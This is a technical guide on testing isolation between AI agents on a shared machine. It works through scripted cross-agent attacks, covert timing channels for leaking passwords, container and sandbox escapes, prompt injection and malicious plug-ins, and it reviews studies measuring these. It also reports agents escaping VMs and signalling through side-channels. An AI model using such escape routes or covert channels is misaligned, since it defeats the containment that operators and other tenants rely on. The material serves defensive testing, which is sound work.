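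In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents testing its sandboxes had found ways to escape virtual machines and to communicate with other agents through hardware side-channels (OpenAI, *Securing our frontier model training environment*; company statement in ETV Bharat, *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026).

On the example machine, a covert channel doesn't help the attacker if he controls only the mail agent. But suppose he also hijacks the bookkeeping agent with a false invoice, and client 2 has blocked that agent's outgoing traffic. The bookkeeping agent could signal a password to the mail agent through timing, and the mail agent could email it out without client 2's firewall detecting anything. A slow channel is poorly suited to copying a large program, but it can carry a password, which is only a few dozen characters long.

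An operator can reduce these leaks by giving each client separate processor cores, but cores often share some cache, and the virtual machines may still share a disk. Putting the clients on separate computers removes the shared processor.

### Choosing a boundary for each agent

Client 1 and client 2 don't trust each other, and their agents can run any program. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own tool in this situation. The operator should give each client a virtual machine and keep the accounts and containers inside it. An attacker who exploits client 1's guest kernel to escape the mail agent's container would still need a flaw in KVM or the monitor to reach client 2.

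But he could reach the coding agent, which runs on the same guest kernel. Client 1 can make this harder by removing the mail agent's shell, so that a malicious email can't make the agent run programs that attack the kernel. If the mail agent needs a shell, it should have its own microVM.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that operators can no longer count on a virtual machine to hold a sufficiently advanced agent, and should treat such an agent like a skilled, persistent human attacker. The warning concerns agents with the tools to build software and search it for flaws, but using a weak model in the mail agent would do little to protect client 2, because an attacker can develop an exploit elsewhere with a stronger model and have the mail agent run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company combines sandboxes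 with monitoring and other safeguards.

If client 2 can't accept the risk of a flaw in KVM or the monitor, the bookkeeping agent should run on a separate computer. This also prevents client 1's agents from using up its memory or timing its processor. The two computers need different administrator passwords and keys. Otherwise, an attacker who steals a login for client 1's computer could use it to get into client 2's without an exploit.

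## How is separation tested against attacks from a neighbouring agent?

An operator can set up each account, container and network rule correctly and still leave a path between two agents, such as a forgotten shared folder. To find such paths, testers attack one agent from another and observe what happens to the victim.

### Model behaviour and boundaries

If a tester tells the mail agent to open client 2's ledgers and it doesn't get them, either the kernel refused the request or the agent's model never made it. Only a refusal by the kernel is evidence about the separation. If the model never made the request, it might do so when the attacker writes a more persuasive email, or client 1 might switch to a model that follows such instructions more readily.

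Li and colleagues asked coding agents to fetch a page from an internal server. Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's agent never tried, though all three used the same model. When a script took the model's place, a shell command reached the server in all three products, so Claude Code's result in the first test doesn't show that it blocks access.

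A boundary is therefore best tested with a script, which always makes the attempt and makes it the same way each time.

Tests with real models show what agents tend to do, but their results can't be read as boundary failures. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 combinations of agent software and model on 328 office tasks with hidden attacks, and found unsafe behaviour in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs. It counts a run as unsafe if the agent causes harm or merely attempts something forbidden, whereas in a test of separation, an attempt that the kernel refuses is a success for the defender.

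Anthropic makes the same distinction between defences: some supervise what an agent does, and others limit what it is able to do.

### Where the attacker starts

Results depend on what the attacker controls at the beginning of the test.

| Starting position | What the attacker can do | How a tester imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending text to the mail agent | Write instructions and hope the model follows them | Send the agent prepared emails |
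| Running commands as the mail agent | Start any program with the agent's UID, files and network access | Run a script under the agent's account, in its container |
| Superuser in the mail agent's container | Also act as any user in the container and undo limits set inside it | Run the script as the container's superuser |

Zhou and colleagues' attacker has only the first position. He controls one source of text, such as a web page or a memory note, and must write it before the run starts. He can't watch the agent or change the text afterwards, whereas a real attacker could read the mail agent's reply and send a better email.

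*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that has a shell in a container. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) treats the code that an agent writes as the attacker. That code may try to read other jobs' files, reach the network, exhaust the machine, fake its own test result or keep running after its job ends.

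The second position is the most useful for the example, because the attacker already controls the mail agent's tools. Testing from the third, as the container's superuser, reveals protections that the operator put in the wrong place. For example, a memory limit enforced by a program inside the container may stop an ordinary user but not the superuser. A protection that holds against the superuser should also hold against the two weaker attackers. The reverse isn't true, so a machine that has resisted only malicious emails remains largely untested.

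The tester also has to state the test's assumptions. Zhao trusts the host's kernel and Aegis OS itself, and assumes the operator has turned off the agent's built-in file and shell tools or redirected them through Aegis OS. If the operator forgets one, the agent can act outside the sandbox and no test of the sandbox will reveal it, so it is worth launching the attack script through every tool the agent actually has.

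Nguyen leaves out attacks on the kernel, and the plan below does too. Scripts can check whether the kernel applies the operator's rules, but not whether it has flaws that nobody has found. Marchand and colleagues add known weaknesses to a container to see whether a model can use them to escape. For safety, they run the container inside a second sandbox with no known weaknesses. This outer sandbox holds a secret text that the model can read only if it gets out of the container. Their test measures the model's skill, while *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) examines the sandbox software, including how much of the host it exposes and how quickly its developers fix flaws.

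### Thirty-six attacks

Each of the three agents can attack the other two, which gives six ordered pairs of attacker and target. The direction matters because the coding agent may have no access to the ledgers while the bookkeeping agent has access to client 1's source code. Four of the pairs cross the boundary between the clients. The other two, between the mail agent and the coding agent, test the boundary within client 1's share.

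An attacker can seek six kinds of access, so the plan has 6 × 6 = 36 tests. The six for the mail agent attacking the bookkeeping agent could look like this:

| Kind of access | What the script tries | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Open a ledger that contains a random marker | The marker turns up in the script's output or the mail agent's files |
| Inspecting or stopping processes | Read the bookkeeping agent's environment, then stop the agent | The script has a marker from the environment, or the agent is no longer running |
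| Connecting to local services | Query the ledger database | The database's log contains the query and its result |
| Altering saved state | Add a line to the agent's memory notes | The notes differ from a copy made before the test |
| Using credentials | Log in to a test service with the bookkeeping agent's key | The service's log records the login |
| Exhausting shared resources | Fill the disk and memory for ten minutes | The bookkeeping agent can't finish a standard job on time |

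The tester has to choose the time limit in the last row before starting the test, because afterwards it would be tempting to choose one that the machine meets. If a script tries two things, the attack counts as successful if either works.

Each victim's data needs its own markers, so that the tester knows whose data leaked. The tests should use invented ledgers and keys that work only on the test service. They should run on a copy of the machine, since some of them stop agents and fill disks. The tester restores the copy before every run, because a false note left over from one run could look like a second success in the next.

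### Running every attack with the separation off

A faulty test can look the same as working protection, because the kernel returns "no such file" both when a script contains a misspelled path and when a mount namespace hides the ledger.

To tell whether the protection stopped an attack or the test was faulty, the tester uses a positive control, which runs the same attack with the protection off, where it should succeed. In the example, this means putting all three agents under one account, without containers, network rules or resource limits. Running all 36 tests both ways takes 72 runs.

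| Separation off | Separation on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | Attack fails | The separation stopped this attack |
| Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | The separation has a gap |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | The test is probably faulty, and its result says nothing about the separation |
| Attack fails | Attack succeeds | The set-up contains a mistake, or the separation itself opened a new path |

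The third row describes a real danger. Li and colleagues planted a forged record in the saved conversations of three coding agents to see whether the agents would load it. All three ignored it at first because it was in the wrong format, but loaded it once the researchers corrected the format. Zhao also ran his attacks without confinement, and all of them succeeded.

### Checking that the agents still work

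A machine that refuses every request would pass all 36 tests. Baig and colleagues' test of a hotel server had the same weakness, because it sent only invalid credentials. The tester therefore also has to check that the mail agent can still receive and answer a message, that the coding agent can edit and compile a program, and that the bookkeeping agent can save a ledger and query its own database. If the mail agent is allowed to send bug reports to the coding agent through a broker, the tester has to check that this works too.

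*RecreationWorld* (2026), which describes test environments for agents that use computers, uses both kinds of check. Before each run, a small program starts under the agent's exact identity and confirms that it can't read the protected files but can write to the agent's workspace. If either check fails, the researchers treat the run as a set-up fault and don't count it as the agent's result. The exact identity matters because an administrator's account might be able to write to a workspace that the agent can't.

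*SideKernel* (2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS and tests whether various sandboxes allow ordinary work. A sandbox passes a test only if it supports the task through a documented feature, not a workaround. The developer of the microVM sandbox also ran the tests, and fixed the pass criteria before the comparison to reduce bias. Operators who test their own machines have the same conflict of interest and can also fix their criteria in advance.

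These tests check only whether a task is possible. A sandbox may pass even if its feature is so awkward to use that people turn the protection off.

### Judging the result

The attacker's own report is poor evidence of whether an attack worked. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused. An attack script may also stop the bookkeeping agent and then crash without reporting anything.

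The tester should check the victim's files, processes and logs from an account that no agent can use. Zhou and colleagues run their checking program on the host, where neither the attacker nor the agent can see it. If the mail agent could write to the results file, an attack could alter the score.

Theft is harder to detect than damage because reading a ledger doesn't change it. The random marker makes theft detectable, since a script that can produce the marker must have read the ledger or a copy. The marker should be long and unusual so that a search for it doesn't match unrelated text. When Li and colleagues searched for the word "kill", they also matched a harmless tool called `activate_skill`.

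The researchers count an attack as blocked only after confirming that it took place. In one experiment, they searched for downloaded material that remained after a task had ended. The search found nothing because two agents had used a download tool that refuses internal addresses, so nothing had been downloaded. If the researchers had not required confirmation of the attack, they would have counted this as a clean result. On the example machine, the host can log the script's system calls, so the tester can check that the script requested the ledger and that the kernel denied the request.

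Li and colleagues classify a run as indeterminate and exclude it if it fails for reasons unrelated to the protection. In a test of two programs editing a file at once, they excluded 12 runs because the agent never finished writing, which left 69. Testers should report how many runs they excluded and why. This matters most when an attack is meant to use up the machine's resources, because a crash that looks accidental may be the attacker's goal.

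When nothing bad happens in a run, Zhou and colleagues count it as a successful defence only if they can confirm that the agent saw the malicious text.

Several other mistakes gave Li and colleagues false results, which they corrected before publication:

- A scan for leftover processes came too late and missed some that had already ended.
- Choosing the newest process as the victim picked out one of the attacking agent's own commands.
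- Automatic retries made one request look like several in the log.
- Someone counted results by hand and got one entry in a summary table wrong.

### Removing one protection at a time

If all 36 attacks succeed with the separation off and fail with it on, the protections work as a set. An ablation tests what each protection contributes by removing it alone and repeating the attacks. When Zhao removed each part of Aegis OS in this way, the attacks that the part guards against succeeded again.

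Suppose the example machine has six protections: separate accounts, strict file modes, namespaces, network rules, a proxy that holds credentials, and resource limits. Testing the machine with each protection removed in turn takes 6 × 36 = 216 runs, while testing every combination would take 2⁶ × 36 = 2,304.

If the mail agent can query the ledger database after the operator removes the network rules, those rules were all that protected it. But removing the mount namespace may change nothing, because the ledger's file permissions still keep the mail agent out. The namespace would still protect the ledger if someone loosened those permissions. To test that, the operator has to keep the namespace, make the ledger readable to everyone, and attack again.

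Some protections can't be removed alone because others depend on them. Putting all the agents back into one account also stops strict file modes from protecting one agent's files from another, and makes per-user firewall rules apply to every agent alike. If an attack then succeeds, it can't be attributed to the loss of any one of these three protections.

A tester can also introduce a small, realistic mistake, which programmers call a mutation, to check whether the tests detect it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a system for enforcing rules on agents' tool calls and uses mutations to check that its tests detect faulty rules. On the example machine, the operator could mount client 2's ledger folder in the mail agent's container and make the files readable to everyone. If the file-reading test still reports a block, the test is wrong.

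Nguyen used mutations, which are deliberate changes, to test a tool that compares the prompts sent to a model. A check that only counted tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, caught 13 of 21 mutations. A check that compared the tokens themselves caught 24 of 24.

### What zero successes mean

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of valid attempts. Zhao counts an attack as successful if it changes host files outside the agent's workspace, reads protected credentials, sends secrets out or crosses between tenants. Zhou and colleagues' rule would count even an attempt as a success, so rates under the two definitions can't be compared.

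The full list of results is more useful than the success rate because it shows which attacks succeeded. One success in 36 tests is a rate of 2.8%, but if that success lets the mail agent read the ledgers, client 2 has lost what the separation was meant to protect.

Even when no attack succeeds, the true rate may be above zero. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which rates are compatible with a result. It contains every rate *p* that satisfies

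|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no successes, *p̂* is 0. Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the upper end of the interval:

p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

| Attempts, none successful | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 36 | 9.6% |
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

The same calculation applies when an outcome occurs in every run. When one occurred in all five of Li and colleagues' runs, the interval for its true rate began at 57%. They therefore report that no exception occurred in five runs, rather than claiming that the outcome always occurs.

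None of Zhao's 80 attacks succeeded against Aegis OS, and the 4.6% in the table is the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate. But only ten were cross-tenant attacks, such as reading another organisation's stored files or sending messages into its internal channel. The limit for those ten alone is 27.8%, which is the relevant figure for an operator worried about neighbours.

Even the 27.8% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and are a random sample of the attacks that matter. Scripted attacks meet neither condition. They aren't a random sample because a tester writes only the attacks he can think of, and an attacker will look for one he missed. They aren't independent because the same request on the same machine will nearly always get the same answer, so repeating a script adds little. An operator could run one script 381 times and claim an attack success rate below 1%,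 but he would know little more than after the first run.

The 36 tests are also not independent of one another. The six file-reading tests use nearly the same script, so one error can invalidate all six. Coding tasks from the same software project similarly tend to succeed or fail together, so Nguyen analysed each project's tasks as a group. The 36 failed attacks don't justify telling client 2 that the risk is below 10%. The interval is better suited to tests with a real model, which may respond differently each time.

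Nguyen tested his software with what he calls canaries, which are scripted attacks whose outcomes are checked automatically. He concludes that passing them "proved little", because versions that passed every canary still had serious flaws. A failed attack does rule out one specific attack path, so a useful report lists each attack, the attacker's starting position and the exact set-up.

The results also stop applying when the set-up changes. Nguyen's software records hashes of the container image, the program code, the settings and the model files. A hash is a short value that changes if the file changes. The software starts an agent only if all eight recorded hashes still match. An operator could use the same check to decide when to repeat the 72 runs.

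### Scoring a sandbox

An operator choosing a product can't run 72 tests on every candidate, but can compare them on paper using georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. It scores seven layers of a sandbox: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026.

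The main score for each layer is its strength, from 0 to 4. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels:

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Full network access |
| 1 | The agent's programs can ignore or bypass it | Proxy settings without a firewall |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | An ordinary container |
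| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or a seccomp filter |
| 4 | The thing to be protected or attacked isn't in the sandbox | No network device, or a microVM with its own kernel |

A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely an operator can adjust the layer. E2B, a service that runs agents in microVMs, gets a strength of 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its passwords in the environment. georgebuilds thinks the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and real passwords, and warns that it gives a false sense of security. Listing the scores separately in a table makes this kind of imbalance easy to spot.

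Fixed rules turn the scores into ratings for seven threats. For example, a product counts as addressing data theft if its file, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2. If an operator combines two products, each layer gets the higher of their scores. This assumes that neither product weakens the other, but a second product that needs access to the Docker socket, for instance, can create a path around the first.

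The scores describe a design and don't show whether it works. A proxy that keeps credentials outside the sandbox gets a strength of 4, but Docker Sandboxes had such a proxy when a flaw let it send real keys to the wrong site. The scores also reflect the strongest settings a product supports, even if those settings are off by default. They don't cover how a particular machine is set up, so they wouldn't change if an operator mounted client 2's ledgers in the mail agent's container.

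The project had scored 26 products. According to TechRadar, nearly all the scores come from documentation, not hands-on tests. The scoring guide says such a score card "should not be treated as a security audit".

The project also provides a program, ast-probe, that runs inside a sandbox and tests the layers directly. It sometimes makes a sandbox look weaker than it is. It may not detect a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel, and it can't detect logs that the host keeps. It also checks whether it can open a protected file for writing but never writes anything, so it misses protections that block only the write itself.

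The probe has a bigger limitation in the example because it examines only one sandbox at a time. From the mail agent's container, it can test whether the network is open, but it has no marker to look for in client 2's ledger and cannot detect whether the bookkeeping agent has stopped working. The guide suggests running the probe automatically to detect changes in a sandbox's settings. It suits that purpose well, since a change in any of the three containers is a reason to repeat the attacks between them.

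## What have published tests found?

Three studies from 2026 tested attacks on systems that confine agents. Zhao ran 80 scripted attacks against Aegis OS in October. In November, Nguyen published the record of seven versions of a container system for coding jobs, including the attacks that got through. Niu, Qu and colleagues compared the agent platforms OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*.

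None of the scripted attacks succeeded against Aegis OS or the last version of Nguyen's system, while 35% to 54% succeeded on the three platforms. The studies gave the attacker different starting positions and counted different things as success, so these results don't show that the platforms are the least secure.

### Eighty attacks on Aegis OS

Zhao wrote ten attacks for each of eight aims, ran them on macOS and Linux, and got the same counts on both. The table compares results under Aegis OS, under an ordinary command-line sandbox, and with no protection. The sandbox imitates the ones built into Claude Code and Codex CLI. It lets the agent write to the real project folder, except for the version history and some settings, and blocks access to three well-known credential folders.

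| Aim of the ten attacks | No protection | Ordinary sandbox, network on | Ordinary sandbox, network off | Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage files | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Read stored credentials | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Send a credential to a forbidden site | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach another organisation's files or agents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Add files to the project that run automatically | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
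| Misuse a credential on an allowed site | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Get half of a conflicting commit accepted | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Overwrite another agent's edit unnoticed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total successes | 80 | 68 | 48 | 0 |

The 80 successes without protection only confirm that the attacks work, since Zhao designed every one to succeed against an unconfined process.

The 68 successes make an ordinary sandbox look less effective than it is. Twenty involve conflicting edits, which such a sandbox isn't designed to resolve, and ten cross a boundary between organisations, which it isn't designed to enforce. Another ten deleted or emptied files inside the project, where the sandbox lets the agent write by design. The file attacks that Zhao describes for Aegis OS involved attempts to write outside the workspace, which an ordinary sandbox should block too.

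The other 28 attacks are more worrying for client 1. Four found passwords in files that the sandbox didn't block, such as those that store logins for Git and package sites. Four put commands into build scripts, which the sandbox didn't protect, although it did protect Git hooks. The remaining 20 sent out or misused a real key from the agent's environment. Switching off the network stopped these 20 but also kept the agent from installing packages.

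Aegis OS stopped all 28. Even with an hour-long approval in force, it held all ten files that run automatically for a person to review. The test ended there, so it doesn't show whether a busy reviewer would notice a malicious line.

One test of Aegis OS checks whether it protects credentials in places nobody listed in advance. The attack tries to read a key from an invented folder called `custom_vault`. The Linux sandbox passes because it hides the user's whole home folder, apart from selected tools and the agent's own files. But the macOS rules that Zhao prints list `custom_vault` as a blocked folder, so the macOS result doesn't show whether a folder with another name would be protected.

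For the ablation, Zhao made test versions of Aegis OS, each with one of eight parts switched off, and repeated all 80 attacks on each version. Without the kernel sandbox, 30 attacks succeeded: those that damaged files, read credentials or sent them to forbidden sites. Without the rule that separates organisations, five succeeded. With any one of the other six parts switched off, all ten attacks with one particular aim succeeded, and no others did. Zhao acknowledges that this pattern is partly by design, because each group of attacks was written to test one part. The results show that every part is needed, but they don't rule out overlap between parts.

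Zhao also estimated how often different rules would have interrupted a developer, using 28,087 tool calls from 52 recorded sessions at one organisation. Asking before every change would have meant 14,974 requests for approval. A private workspace with approval at each commit would have cut this to 1,397, and Aegis OS with standing approvals to 315. With so few requests, nobody checks most of the agent's steps, so security depends on the sandbox.

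The sandbox has known gaps. On macOS, a confined process may be able to get a system service to start a program outside the sandbox, and Zhao leaves the fix to future work. The Linux version doesn't yet use seccomp or Landlock. It also needs unprivileged user namespaces, so Zhao relaxed Ubuntu's restriction on them on the test machine. The microVM option produces settings for a virtual machine but doesn't yet run one.

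### The ten attacks between organisations

The attacks between organisations most closely resemble an attack by client 1's mail agent on client 2. In the unprotected run, a process opened the confidential files of ten organisations directly from the disk. In the run with Aegis OS, an agent from an eleventh organisation made ten tool calls through the gateway, each to send a message to one of the ten organisations or to fetch one of its stored files. One policy rule blocked them all.

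Opening a file and making a tool call are different attacks, so the unprotected run doesn't show whether the attacks in the protected run would have succeeded without the protection. The ablation shows this for only some of them. With the policy rule off, the five messages got through, which confirms that the rule had stopped them. The five fetches still failed because the file store has its own check, which rejects requests from other organisations. Zhao then added a similar second check to the message system.

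The attacker on the example machine doesn't need these tools, because he can run shell commands as the mail agent. Zhao doesn't report trying to read another organisation's files with shell commands. The macOS rules block reads only in the listed credential locations, so they wouldn't stop a process from reading another organisation's workspace or stored files if it found them on the disk.

On Linux, the same attempt would probably fail with the default settings, because the sandbox hides the home folders and the temporary directory, where Aegis OS keeps its workspaces. The rest of the disk is read-only but visible. If an operator moved the workspaces to a separate disk, ordinary file permissions might be their only protection. A script run inside one organisation's sandbox could test this by searching for a marker placed in another's workspace.

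The default permissions also automatically allow messages between verified agents on the same workstation, apparently even agents in different organisations. After the ablation, Zhao limited some of these messages to agents whose processes are running. Zhao describes registering the ten target organisations and storing files for them, but doesn't mention starting agents in them. Both clients' agents run all the time on the example machine, so the exception for running agents could matter more there than the ten refusals.

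### Passing every test with a faulty sandbox

Zhao reports that, on Linux, the attacks on files and credentials at first failed for the wrong reason. The sandbox set up the agent's folders inside the temporary directory, then covered them with an empty private directory, so the agent couldn't have reached its own work either. Checking that the agent could still write to its workspace would have exposed the mistake.

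The test program also made the opposite mistake and counted a sandbox as compromised when it had only failed to reach its proxy. Zhao fixed both errors and repeated the tests.

Nguyen's record contains a more serious warning about scripted tests. The system it describes runs coding agents for a competition where each job is to fix a fault in a public Python project. Eight jobs run at once on one workstation, and each executes commands that a small language model writes. After each version of the system passed its scripted tests, reviewers attacked it.

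| Version | Scripted tests passed | Severe problems demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A container for each command | 52 of 52 | 4 |
| 2. The same design with stricter settings | 60 of 60 | 4 |
| 3. One container for each job | 98 of 98 | 1 |
| 4 to 6. A filter on requests to the model, then a tighter one | 134 of 134, 159 of 159, 191 of 191 | None, but some of medium severity |
| 7. Final version | 200 of 200 | None, and none of medium severity |

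The second version passed only 57 of its 60 tests until the builders corrected the tests. The builders found one of the nine severe problems, and independent reviewers found the other eight.

None of the nine broke through the container's namespaces or gained extra privileges. They all used something that the host shared with the container.

Five of the problems arose when software on the host handled files that an agent had written. In the first, an installation step ran the agent's code outside the container. In the second and third, host software followed links that the agent had planted, which exposed one host file and overwrote another. In the fourth, the clean-up program followed such links. In the fifth, the host made a full copy of a file that had a large listed size but took up little disk space.

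Three problems let a job use up the host's disk. One job reserved 10 GiB in 5 milliseconds. After the builders tightened the settings, another still reserved 6 GiB in 12 milliseconds, and a third created 200,000 files in 2.4 seconds. A program that checks the disk every minute would react too late, so the operator needs limits that the kernel enforces.

The last problem was in the model server, which all jobs shared. It could fetch web addresses named in a request, so an agent without network access could use it to reach the network.

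On the example machine, the same weaknesses could appear in a backup program, a log viewer or a tool that merges the coding agent's work. Such programs often have more rights than the agents whose files they read. Each should have access to only one client's files and should not follow links that lead outside those files.

### The final version of Nguyen's system

The final version runs each job as an ordinary user in a new container with no network access, no capabilities, a seccomp filter and a read-only system directory. A job may use up to 2 processors, 10 GiB of memory and 4,096 processes, and its temporary storage has limits on both total size and number of files.

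The job can reach the outside only through its own Unix socket. A forwarder at the other end accepts only text requests to the model, checks their fields against an allowlist, and limits their size and frequency. This also blocks the route through the model server.

With the stricter container, the system accepted every known correct repair and rejected every empty one on 481 tasks, as the previous version had. It completed about 250 jobs an hour.

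AI agents wrote the system, and separate AI agents attacked it. A human owner approved the isolation, the machine time and the release, but Nguyen uses "verified" to mean checked by AI agents, not by people. The attacking agents found severe problems that the scripts had missed. But AI reviewers may overlook the same things as AI builders, so the clean final result would be stronger if human specialists had also tried to break in.

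Nguyen's claim covers only the attacks tested and code that can't exploit the kernel. The containers don't use separate UID ranges. The code that reads the agents' requests runs in the trusted part of the system, so a flaw there could be serious. A job can also slow down the others through the shared model server while staying within its limits.

A shared component can interrupt several jobs at once even without an attacker. An experiment with 4,620 jobs stopped three times: when the runner (the program that manages the containers) reached its limit on open files, when something outside the system terminated it, and when the model server ran out of memory. Each stop interrupted eight jobs. If a mail agent and a bookkeeping agent share a model server, the mail agent may be able to stop the bookkeeping agent without breaking any boundary.

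The published software is a slightly changed copy of the tested system, with some names replaced and two tests rewritten. Nguyen hasn't run that copy in a container, so anyone who installs it should repeat the 200 tests.

### Three platforms and five models

Niu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker supplies the material an agent works with. They wrote 406 tasks: 100 with malicious skills or plug-ins, 60 with tampered memory or settings, 146 in which passwords might leak during ordinary work, and 100 with instructions hidden in documents. Each task ran in a new container with the real platform software and invented passwords. A program then looked for those passwords in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs, or checked whether the agent had followed the attacker's instructions.

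They ran every task on each platform with five models. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

The success of attacks often depended more on the model than on the platform. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences, cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 by more than two thirds but made almost no difference with Claude Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, hidden instructions succeeded more often on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%). A boundary enforced by the kernel wouldn't depend on the model in this way.

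SeClaw's lead also comes partly from features it lacks. It can't load plug-ins that come with skills, which rules out 20 of the attacks, and it doesn't have the settings that another six try to change. Leaving out these 26 tasks on both platforms would narrow its lead over OpenClaw from 18.6 points to between 13 and 15.

The plug-in attacks are the most useful result for an operator with several tenants. They succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, because a plug-in runs inside the gateway and never passes through the model. If two tenants shared a gateway, a malicious plug-in installed by one could use all of the gateway's rights, including access to the other's data. This supports OpenClaw's rule of using a separate gateway for each trust boundary.

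NemoClaw runs the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts, but its average was only 1.8 points below OpenClaw's. With 2,030 runs per platform, a difference that small could be chance. Niu and colleagues conclude that such coarse separation contributes little. This conclusion is fair for these tasks, but the invented passwords were in the agent's own workspace, which its tools need to access. Separate accounts protect one party's files from another, and these tests had no second party with private files.

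### The 14-point fall

SeClaw keeps a separate context for each messaging channel. Niu and colleagues credit this isolation with an attack success rate 14 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's. The comparison uses 22 of the 406 tasks. Each platform ran them with five models, for a total of 110 runs, so the difference is about 15 runs.

In 12 of the tasks, an agent reads passwords for one job and repeats them in an unrelated job later in the same conversation. The other 10 involve several agents. One agent writes a review of the project's settings, including passwords, into a shared workspace, and another agent reads the review when it starts up.

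The comparison can't isolate the effect of separate contexts, because SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many other ways. For example, it also checks the agent's output for passwords. Niu and colleagues attribute a 12-point fall across all 146 password tasks to that check. Those tasks include the same 22, so some of the improvement is counted towards both defences. Niu and colleagues say the defences still need to be tested one at a time.

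Client 2 would learn little from even a reliable 14-point fall. The agents in the ten shared-workspace tasks could read each other's files by design. On the example machine, the bookkeeping agent's files are private, and client 2 needs to know whether the mail agent can get to them anyway. A separate context wouldn't stop the mail agent from opening a ledger with a shell command.

### What the three studies tested and left out

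| | Zhao | Nguyen | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | The developer of Aegis OS | AI agents, some building the system and others attacking it | Researchers from universities and companies |
| What the attacker controls | Commands in a sandbox, or an agent's tool calls | Code in a container | Documents, skills, plug-ins or saved state |
| What the result mainly measures | Whether Aegis OS applies its rules | Whether code can harm the host or other jobs | How the model and platform together handle hostile material |
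| Who the neighbours are | Ten organisations registered for the test | Other jobs of the same owner | In ten tasks, agents that share a workspace |

Niu and colleagues had the least reason to favour one platform. One of them works at NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw, but NemoClaw did only slightly better than OpenClaw in their tests.

None of the studies tested an attack by one client's running agent on another's when each agent had its own files, passwords and account or container. Zhao's test included separate organisations, but all the attacks went through the gateway. Nguyen's reviewers attacked real containers, but all the jobs belonged to one owner. Each job also lasted only minutes and started afresh, so it had no long-term memory that another job could alter.

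Neither Zhao nor Niu and colleagues tested whether one agent could stop another agent's process or use up its memory. All three studies left out unknown kernel flaws and leaks through timing.

Only Nguyen's reviewers kept looking for new attacks as the design changed. Half of the severe problems they found involved host software that handled the agents' files. Aegis OS also depends on such software to copy, compare and merge files that agents have written. Zhao's 80 attacks test whether Aegis OS resolves conflicting edits correctly, but none plants a link for it to follow.
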